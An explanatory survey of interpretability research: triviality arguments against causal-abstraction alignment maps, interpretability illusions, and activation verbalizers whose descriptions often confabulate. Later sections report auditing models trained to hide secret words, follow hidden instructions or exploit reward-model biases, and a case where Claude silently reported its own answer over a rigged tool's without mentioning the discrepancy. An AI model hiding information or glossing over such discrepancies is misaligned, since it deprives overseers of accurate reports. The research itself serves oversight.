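4. The network is large enough. Each of the algorithm's variables can have its own neuron, the order of the layers can match the order in which the algorithm computes the variables, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
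5. The network gives the correct answer to every input.

The swaps take their values from real runs, or from runs that include earlier swaps. The map must be reversible and treat each layer separately, as the rotation in distributed alignment search does. Unlike a rotation, it has no other restrictions on where it can send an activation.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a network compares two pairs of digits and has a layer that gives each of the 16 inputs a different activation. Regardless of how the network actually works, we can "show" that this layer holds the rival account's variable $D_1$, which is 1 if the first digit equals the third.

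We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading their digits as a binary number, so (1,0,0,0) is 8 and (1,1,0,1) is 13. The map turns the layer's activations into two coordinates. On an ordinary run, both coordinates equal the input's number, so input 8 gives (8, 8) and input 13 gives (13, 13). We declare that the first coordinate stands for $D_1$. We can easily read the value of $D_1$ from it, because the input's number determines all four digits.

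Swapping the first coordinate from input 8 into a run on input 13 gives (8, 13). No ordinary run produces this pair, so we are free to choose which activations it stands for. The rival account predicts "no" for this swap, so we let (8, 13) stand for a spare setting of the activations that makes the network output "no". The third assumption guarantees that one exists. After we do the same for the other 239 mixed pairs, the rival has an IIA of 100%. To support the pairwise model instead, we would let (8, 13) stand for a setting that gives "yes".

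The trick also works for an infinite list of inputs, because activations are real numbers. A tiny change to a setting that clearly gives "no" will not change the answer, so each answer has a whole region of settings, with more points than even an infinite list could contain. The mixed codes fit in a list, so there is always an unused setting for the next one. The full proof builds such maps one layer at a time.

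The map in this construction already contains the algorithm's answer to every swap, and the network only has to turn a suitable activation into that answer. The score is therefore almost no evidence about the network, since it mostly reflects how the map was built. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The construction fails if the map must be a rotation, because a rotation moves every activation by the same rule and can't send each mixed code to a separately chosen destination.

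The theorem does not cover the small network from earlier because its first layer merges inputs, which violates the second assumption. False accounts could still fit a network that violates an assumption, but no map can recover $D_1$ from this layer because the merging loses the information needed to do so. The merging rules out only accounts that need that information.

Language models probably have less protection of this kind. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly never merges two inputs, if we ignore rounding. They also trained a small network on a version of the pairs task in which each object is a list of four numbers. Among 1.28 million random inputs, no two gave the same hidden activations.

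That network did push some inputs very close together, though. In its third layer, the smallest distance found between inputs with the same answer was about 0.0003, compared with 0.09 for inputs with different answers. The network had nearly discarded the differences that didn't affect the answer, but a sufficiently complex map could still use them.

### Training the maps in practice

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest matched variables with whole neurons, the next were linear, like those in distributed alignment search, and the most complex were reversible neural networks.

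Their most informative test used networks whose algorithm they already knew. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both of the first two pairs or in both of the last two. The "And-Or-And" algorithm computes these two conditions and checks whether either is true. The "And-Or" algorithm computes whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer. The researchers trained a separate network to use each algorithm, then tested both algorithms as accounts of each network. The table shows the approximate IIA at the second layer, where they had trained each network to hold its algorithm's variables.

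| The network's real algorithm | True account, linear map | False account, linear map | False account, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | 100% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| And-Or | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The test identified the right algorithm in both networks with a linear map, but could barely distinguish them with a non-linear one. The researchers computed these scores on examples they had not used to train the maps, so testing on held-out data of the same kind is not enough to catch the problem.

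The maps could make an algorithm fit even networks that had learned nothing. On the two-pair task, an untrained network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80%. Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver's name is the first or the second of the two. With a non-linear map, it fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can already do the task.

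The largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, became able to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The researchers say this inclines them to believe that the model stores the variable linearly, but that they can't formally justify the inference. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

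Geiger and colleagues describe these experiments differently in their paper on computational explanation, writing that the maps were strikingly difficult to find and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is true of one algorithm for the two-pair task, whose intermediate variable is an exact copy of the first object. The map's IIA for this algorithm stayed at around 50%, and did not exceed 55% even on the 1.28 million training examples. With only 1,000 training examples, the map reached over 99% on those examples, which suggests that it could memorise a short list of swaps but lacked the capacity for a long one.

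However, non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer for the two algorithms that compare the objects within a pair. The maps for the language models took some effort to train, and their scores often stayed low for a long time before improving suddenly. In one of five separately trained copies of the largest model, the search for a map failed even though the model could do the task. The difficulty of learning the maps can therefore keep some false accounts from passing, but it did not do so for the networks in the table.

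### The older argument about rocks

Philosophers made similar arguments decades earlier. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the idea that a physical system performs a computation whenever someone can match its states with the computation's states. A rock, for example, passes through different physical states as it warms in the sun. We could label the first one "add the ones", the next "carry the 1" and the next "add the tens", and by this standard the rock would be doing addition. These are called "triviality arguments" because they imply that the claim to perform a computation is trivially true of almost anything.

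David Chalmers responded in 1996 by requiring more structure. On his view, a computation's state has several components, and each must correspond to a part of the physical system. The parts must also affect one another as the components do, even in situations that never arise. The rock fails this requirement because our labels match only one sequence of events, so they give us no reason to think the rock would have reached a different total if we had started with different numbers.

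Causal abstraction makes similar demands. Geiger and colleagues consider the new theorem a stronger triviality argument, which plausibly also works against the earlier causal theories. The theorem requires a network that already gives the right answers, so it doesn't apply to rocks. But it meets the demand for separate parts in an unexpected way, by scrambling a whole layer and then dividing the result into parts.

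Requiring the parts to be groups of actual neurons would block the scrambling, but it would also rule out rotations, and distributed alignment search found the pairwise model in a trained network only by using a rotation. A useful restriction has to allow the ways networks actually store information, which researchers don't fully know. Some small networks store sequences in a form that no linear map can separate, although Geiger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

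### Control and the route a network takes

Geiger and colleagues accept what follows from the theorem, because they hold that a network implements any algorithm to which such a map connects it. They reason that someone with the map could control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation of what the network does.

Their example is a circuit for the pairs task that compares the first pair, computes the final answer from all four digits in a single step, and outputs that answer. We can call the results of the first two steps $E_1$ and $E_2$. No part of the circuit compares the second pair by itself. Even so, we can recover the pairwise model's variables:

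$$B_1=E_1,\qquad B_2=[E_1=E_2].$$

If the first pair matches and the answer is yes, for instance, the second pair must match too.

Controlling the circuit in these terms is awkward. To set $B_1$ to 0 without changing $B_2$, an experimenter must hold $E_1$ at 0 and replace the rule for $E_2$ with one that gives the opposite of $[A_3=A_4]$. Many people would say that this circuit does not use the pairwise method. Geiger and colleagues think it does implement the method, and that people are reluctant to say so because they sense that the method explains the circuit badly.

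A dispute about distributed alignment search raises the same question of whether control is enough. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping a subspace of a layer can create an "interpretability illusion". As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, the swap may change the output by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the feature the researcher had in mind.

A layer of three numbers is enough to show how this could happen. For an input $x$, let

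$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0,\qquad h_3=x,\qquad y=h_3+2h_2.$$

The output $y$ equals $x$, and $x$ reaches it only through $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is dormant because it is always 0.

Suppose a researcher claims that the sum $h_1+h_2$ stands for $x$. With 2 as the base and 6 as the source, the activations are (2, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 6). The swap raises the sum from 2 to 6 and leaves the perpendicular direction $h_1-h_2$ at its base value of 2, as any swap in rotated coordinates would. This gives $h_1=4$ and $h_2=2$, so the output is $2+2\times 2=6$, as the claim predicts. The output matches the prediction for any base and source, so the IIA is 100%.

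The swap works only because it activates $h_2$, which is 0 on every real input. We can show this by running the network on 6 while holding $h_3$ at 2. The sum is then 6 without any artificial change to $h_1$ or $h_2$, but the output is 2. Swapping whole neurons would also have revealed the problem, since copying $h_1$ or $h_2$ from the source changes nothing. Taking values from real runs therefore doesn't guarantee realistic activations when the map mixes neurons.

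Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. Sutter and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports a further argument, that explanations from distributed alignment search still let people predict and manipulate the network. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the original criticism and the reply.

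The reply is convincing for someone who only wants to control the output, since changing $h_1+h_2$ in the example above does so reliably. But a mechanistic explanation is supposed to describe how the network normally produces its answer, and the claim that it normally uses this sum would be false.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues propose that a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in untested circumstances. Researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, they often want to know how it will respond to further training, and most tasks have no exact boundary. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs match when one pair is shapes and the other is faces. If the child uses the pairwise method and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference. If the child fails, the internal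 state that seemed to mean "same" meant something narrower.

This requirement could exclude the maps in the proof, which assign an activation to each mixed code separately and so do not cover inputs outside the list. Geiger and colleagues support it with a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps. They found that locating causal variables helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, including some where other prediction methods could fail. For example, the price-range task might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, models succeeded when they correctly matched the new input to an algorithm they already had.

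That result is a good reason to look for causal variables with linear maps. It is weaker evidence that generalisation can separate true accounts from false ones, because it doesn't show that a false account with a more flexible map would have made worse predictions.

Testing on new kinds of input can expose a map that works on a network with no relevant ability. In Sutter and colleagues' main tests on sentences about two people, the same names could appear in both the training and the test sentences. When they used entirely different names for testing, the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. Wu and colleagues' alignments for an untrained copy of LLaMA had also failed in new conditions.

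It is less clear that tests on new kinds of input can expose a false account of a trained network. The test with new names used only one algorithm. In the experiment with two known algorithms, the false accounts passed on fresh examples, but these were of the same kind as the training examples. A stronger test would combine the two designs by fitting a flexible map to a false account of a trained network and then testing the map on a new kind of input.

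A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, raises a related problem that doesn't depend on complex maps. In one version, a network receives two numbers that are equal in every example. It copies the first into a hidden unit, which determines the output. The claim that the unit copies the second number is false, but it correctly predicts every ordinary answer and the result of every swap of the hidden unit. It fails only when the two numbers differ.

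In the comments below the post, one reader replies that such an account should be restricted to cases where the numbers are equal. The reader points out that networks sometimes learn methods that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, so an explanation may be worth having even if it covers only typical cases. The post's author answers that the restriction would make the predictions correct without making the account a good description of the mechanism.

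The author is right about this, since the account still names the wrong cause. Failure on new inputs also doesn't always refute an explanation of the network's behaviour on the old ones, because the network may have switched to a different method. But the author's claim that the puzzle reveals a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction seems too strong. The inputs are variables too, so an experimenter can set one to 0 and the other to 1 and see which one the output follows. This is easy with two numbers but harder with text, where two properties may occur together in every natural sentence, and a sentence that separates them may be so strange that the network processes it differently.

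## How language models that describe activations work, and how accurate they are

Every test so far has started from an account that somebody had already proposed. An *activation verbalizer*, a language model that takes another model's activation as input and writes text about it, could supply many such accounts. A language model turns each token it reads into a list of numbers. If the two models have the same architecture, that list is as long as an activation, so a researcher can give the verbalizer an activation in place of a token's list.

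Early methods used ordinary language models to describe activations, without training them for the task. Newer methods train the model that describes the activations, called the verbalizer, either to answer questions about them or to describe them well enough for a second model to reconstruct them from the description.

### Activation oracles

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about activations in ordinary language. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they first collected activations from a target model, pairing each with a question and its answer, and then fine-tuned a verbalizer to give the answer from the activation and the question. For example, if the target model is instructed to talk like a pirate and the question is about the assistant's tone, the right answer follows from the instruction.

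In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads.

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activations $v_1,\dots,v_K$ at one layer.
2. The oracle receives a prompt with the layer number, $K$ placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
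3. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

4. The oracle's remaining layers run as usual, and it writes an answer.

The formula scales the inserted activation $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, the activation it is added to, so only the direction of $v_i$ matters. For example, if $v_i$ has length 50 and $h_i$ has length 10, the formula shrinks $v_i$ to length 10 before the addition.

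The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are LatentQA's questions about instructions. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle receives the activations for a few tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This last task needs no labels, so its examples can be made from any text.

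Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models fine-tuned to withhold information. Some of these models play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On models that follow hidden, encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Its training included no activations from fine-tuned models, so the skill seems to transfer. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle frequently guesses wrong, and that it answers even when its confidence is low because its training never rewarded expressing doubt.

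### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle on questions requires known answers, and nobody has these for most of what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a design from Anthropic that doesn't need them. A *verbalizer* turns an activation into a description of up to about 500 tokens, and a *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study.

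Let $h$ be an activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ a description that the verbalizer $AV$ writes for it, and $AR(z)$ the reconstructor's guess. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*,

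$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect recovery. Scoring a description in this way is a *reconstruction test*.

The first of two training stages used supervised examples, because an untrained copy of the target model writes nonsense when it receives a late-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce this summary from the activation at the cut-off, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This stage gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4.

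Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are educated guesses about what the activation contains. One text about Korean court politics stops mid-name at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude noted in its summary that the next token must help complete "Joseon". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this stage introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings persists through the rest of training.

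The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and each earns a reward of

$$r(h,z)=-\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert^2.$$

In the versions for open models, the training algorithm then makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions that score higher than the others in their group. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions to improve its guesses. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its first-stage behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* explains that without this penalty, the verbalizer could write text that the reconstructor can use but people can't understand. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

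The finished autoencoders reach a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6–0.8. At 0.7, the squared error of the reconstruction is 30% of the error from always guessing the average activation. FVE does not measure what share of the claims in the text are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar design that Chalnev developed independently. Descriptions from Chalnev's system picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high retrieval score mostly as confirmation that the cycle from activation to text and back worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

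### True themes and false details

A *confabulation* is a fluent but false statement in a generated explanation about the input or the internal state. Only claims about the input are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract these claims from the autoencoder's descriptions and compare them with the target model's input text.

Claims about themes were right more often than claims about specifics. For a text about Korean historical records, the description got the subject right but named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text does not mention. Like this one, most false claims were related to the text's subject. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat.

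The researchers also compared descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text. They trust a claim more when it recurs, because claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the ten descriptions are not independent evidence, because neighbouring activations come from almost the same text and the same verbalizer described them all.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model split each description into claims and checked whether the source text supported them. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Another judge, given only the descriptions, still answered 79–86% of classification questions about the source text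 correctly. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

One of their examples shows that a description can identify the topic of a text but get a name wrong. In the source text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that the text is giving somebody's real name, but incorrectly suggests "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two sound a little like Grizzell, so the activation may contain some information about the spelling.

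These percentages don't measure false claims about the network's internal state. If the network inferred something that its input neither stated nor implied, and the verbalizer reported it correctly, the judge would presumably count the claim as unsupported.

Lek and colleagues disagree with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic about the effect of training. They used the same method to train new autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The two groups studied different target models and used different judges, so their results could both be correct. Neither group found that training reduces confabulation. The Anthropic researchers had some reason to expect that it would, because deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the reward depends only on how close the recovered activation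 is to the original, so a description that names the wrong Korean king could still earn a good reward if the name helps the reconstructor produce an activation about Korean history.

### A different reward

Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA in response to a weakness in the reconstruction reward. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. The description "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the reconstructor must still output a single guess of length 1. If it guesses $(1,0)$, the squared error is 0 when the activation is $(1,0)$ and 4 when it is $(-1,0)$, an average of 2. With no description, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess of length 1 has a lower average error in either case, so the verbalizer gets no more reward for a true and informative description than for no description.

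In general, if $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit description $z$, the lowest possible expected error is

$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert.$$

A description that narrows the possibilities without changing their average therefore earns nothing extra.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose right, which lowers its error. The verbalizer's reward combines these errors over many levels of noise. In the example, the reward for "horizontal" is about $\log 2$ higher than for an uninformative description, which is the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

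The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted. Anthropic's release did not include an autoencoder for Apertus.

| Target model | Anthropic's release | Same method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Accuracy on the classification questions differed by less than one percentage point between the retrained autoencoders and Flow-NLA. With Flow-NLA, predictions of whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification were more accurate for Gemma but less accurate for the other two models, by four points for Apertus.

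This is progress, but most claims still lack support in the source. The argument about averages shows only that the old reward overlooks some true information, not that the new reward discourages false claims. Lek and colleagues say that the new one may still reward unsupported wording. They relied on automated judges throughout.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to convert an activation back into text, with extra training that rewards it for recovering the gist, details and wording of the source. A separate model then answers questions from that text alone. This limits what the second model can make up about the activation, but it makes the explicit goal recovering the input, which a researcher usually already has.

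### Whether the activation adds anything to the text

A verbalizer can produce a true description without having learned it from the activation, for example by guessing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audited 1,517 claims from an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, therefore distinguishes whether a claim is true from whether it has a basis in the activation.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in September 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues examined what verbalizers add to the input text. They call information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The verbalizer received activations from a text about, for example, the United States, and had to name the country's currency. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the same model the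 text and the question, without the activations. The table shows how often the LatentQA-trained verbalizers and the ordinary model answered correctly.

| Question | Llama, activations | Llama, text only | Ministral, activations | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 82% | 77% | 85% |
| Country a food comes from | 45% | 58% | 48% | 45% |
| Position an athlete plays | 66% | 59% | 59% | 57% |
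| Sport an athlete plays | 84% | 76% | 78% | 83% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 43% | 39% | 67% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 61% | 68% |

On average, the activations gave no advantage. For Llama, the verbalizer did better on both questions about athletes, but its LatentQA training had also taught it to answer briefly, and the test counted only answers within the first 20 tokens.

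Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. This copy did about as well as the verbalizer on most of the questions. Success on them is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer does more than recover the input text (*text inversion*), though the result doesn't prove that verbalizers work this way.

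In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people. When the facts fitted stereotypes about each name, the Llama verbalizer named the person's country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the names, the rate fell to 3%. With invented countries, foods and sports, the verbalizer scored zero on every question, although the target model had learned the facts.

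They also reversed the set-up by teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer and not to the target model. The target's activations could not contain the facts, so a verbalizer that described only those activations should have scored zero. Instead, it gave the answer it had been taught 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer could have known the invented options only from its own training.

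The zero scores are harder to interpret than this last result, because a model can know a fact without representing it while reading the person's name. Linear probes that Li and colleagues trained on a similar set of invented facts reached only 18–38%.

### Attempts to get past text inversion

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts. For open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training set. Accuracy reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but the extra training data made no clear difference for that model. These scores are low, but the prompt contained only a name, so text inversion can't explain them. The secret words in the Taboo game were also absent from the prompts.

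In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two, then write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but that the first part's activations might plausibly answer. On their new benchmark, where 0 is chance, the new questions alone raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310. Combining them with other changes, such as using activations from five layers at once, raised it to 0.435.

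One of the benchmark's tasks is to explain why Qwen3-8B is about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given a single activation and 2.10 when given the activations for the last 50 tokens. Although 2.10 is a poor score, it was better than Qwen3-8B's own score when asked the same question with the full text. So activations can add something beyond the text, at least on this task.

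Bauer and colleagues also filtered out unreliable answers by asking the oracle for the secret word in the Taboo game ten times and keeping its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met this threshold. They still describe their gains in capability as marginal, and note that in many settings a person could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

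Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that descriptions from an autoencoder have an advantage because no question hints at the answer. When they fine-tuned their verbalizer to answer questions, small changes in wording moved its scores by about ten percentage points. In one case the subject was bypassing electronic locks, but the oracle gave a made-up explanation about a memorable brand name.

The researchers' best example of an unprompted discovery involves an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before Claude wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The same happened in conversations that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They suspected faulty training data, and later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but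 the answer had not.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found further evidence by testing activations that no text produced. They combined activations as in the analogy "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". The descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely the subtracted one. There was no source text to recover, so the verbalizer must have been responding to the combined activation.

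It is harder to rule out the verbalizer's own knowledge as the source of a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on fake documents about a fictional Oxford study, and then trained to exploit the biases the study listed. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes mentioned the study, although the autoencoder's training text never did. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the documents. An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned can use the descriptions whether the information came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights, but a researcher who claims that a particular activation represents the study still has to rule out the weights.

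### Blind spots

A verbalizer can also leave out something that the activation contains. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied this with versions of Qwen3-8B that each played Taboo with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They trained some oracles on activations from the original Qwen and others on activations from the Taboo players, using the same training questions for all of them. They could then compare how well the oracles discovered a player's word, including oracles trained on that player.

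It was the worst. The table shows the results for players that gave helpful hints and whose fine-tuning consisted entirely of Taboo data.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A player with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A player with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The blind spot depended on the oracle's training. When a player had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" and the "moon" oracle tended to miss "moon". A probe on one of the oracle's late layers could still identify the secret word far more often than chance, so the information had reached the oracle. Removing the fine-tuning from the oracle's layers 18–23 restored the word's probability more than removing it from any other group of layers.

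Bersia and Gaintseva don't establish why this happens. The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret word because the word left a trace in all of the oracle's training activations but was hardly ever the answer to a question. The study covers one model and five words, and the effect was smaller for players that refused to give hints.

This gives an auditor only weak evidence that a model doesn't represent something when an oracle fails to mention it. It is also a reason to train the verbalizer on the original model and then apply it to the suspect one, as Karvonen and colleagues did. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that this works for natural language autoencoders too. When they applied the autoencoders to lightly fine-tuned versions of four models, reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

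### What the designers exclude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their autoencoder reads out what an activation encodes at one point in the network, but currently can't show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm the network runs. The verbalizer is itself a black box, so nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also concede that their oracles give answers without exposing the mechanism behind them.

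Even a perfectly accurate description of an activation would give only part of a mechanistic explanation. When a model computes 36 + 59, for example, the description might correctly identify a carry of 1 encoded in an activation at layer 10, but it would omit the rules that determine the carry and its effects. Reconstructing the activation from the description would not reveal those rules either.

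People can fill in these rules by reading several descriptions together, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in one case. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The researchers concluded from the descriptions at different tokens that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and later looked back at that answer instead of the tool's.

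They checked this story by tracing features, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done for 36 + 59. The trace confirmed that Claude had computed an answer ending in 91 in advance. It also showed that Claude used both numbers in writing its reply, and gave more weight to the one it had computed.

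## Whether recovering an activation from text makes the text a causal explanation

A reconstructor can recover an activation perfectly from a description that explains nothing about what the activation does. The simplest example is a description that quotes the input. In the small network that compares two pairs, a reconstructor can work out from the text "the input is 1, 1, 0, 1" that the first hidden layer is (0,0,0,1), and it can do the same for the other 15 inputs. It could therefore reach an FVE of 1. But a reader wouldn't learn from these texts that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together record whether the first pair matches, or how that result affects the answer.

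Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this "input inversion" and list it as one way their training could go wrong. Their verbalizer sometimes quotes sentences from the input, but it can't quote everything because the training texts are longer than a description can be.

Limiting the text's length doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we replace everything after the small network's first hidden layer with the rule $y=h_1+h_2$, where an output of 0 still means yes and anything above 0 means no. The new network answers yes when the first pair matches, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are then both 0, and no when it differs. The first layer's activations stay the same, so any description of them gets the same reconstruction score as before. But $h_3$ and $h_4$, which used to affect the answer, now have no effect on it. In any network of this kind, an activation depends on the input and the earlier layers,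 while its effects depend on the later ones. A score computed only from activations and text therefore can't distinguish two networks that differ only in their later layers. This also applies to Flow-NLA, the alternative from Lek and colleagues, because its reward depends only on the activation and the text.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the whole target model, including its later layers, so it might contain information about what the activations do. Some of its statements about the activations' effects may therefore be true, but the reconstruction test doesn't reward them for being true.

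### Identifying a state and characterizing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld imagine describing a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first clause *identifies* the state, and may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. The second *characterizes* the state by its role. Replacing the second clause with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reconstruction score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed activation, so a false clause could score as well as a true one.

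Their contrast case is the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first suggests how Texas gets the model from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score them equally. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California's, and the answer changed to Sacramento. That should not have happened if the Texas features had played no part in choosing the capital. Šekrst and Geld note that this test is also imperfect, because the features come from a replacement model. But Lindsey and colleagues measured the effect on Claude's own output, so predictions from a misleading replacement model would tend to fail.

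By this argument, a reconstruction score can't certify a characterizing clause, but it doesn't follow that such clauses are usually false. If a state's role is correlated with its position among the other activations, a true account of the role could help the reconstructor. The existing evidence doesn't settle how often this happens. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions, deleting false claims related to the input's subject hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false ones. This suggests that the reconstructor uses claims that are nearly right, but all the claims were about the input, not about what the activation does.

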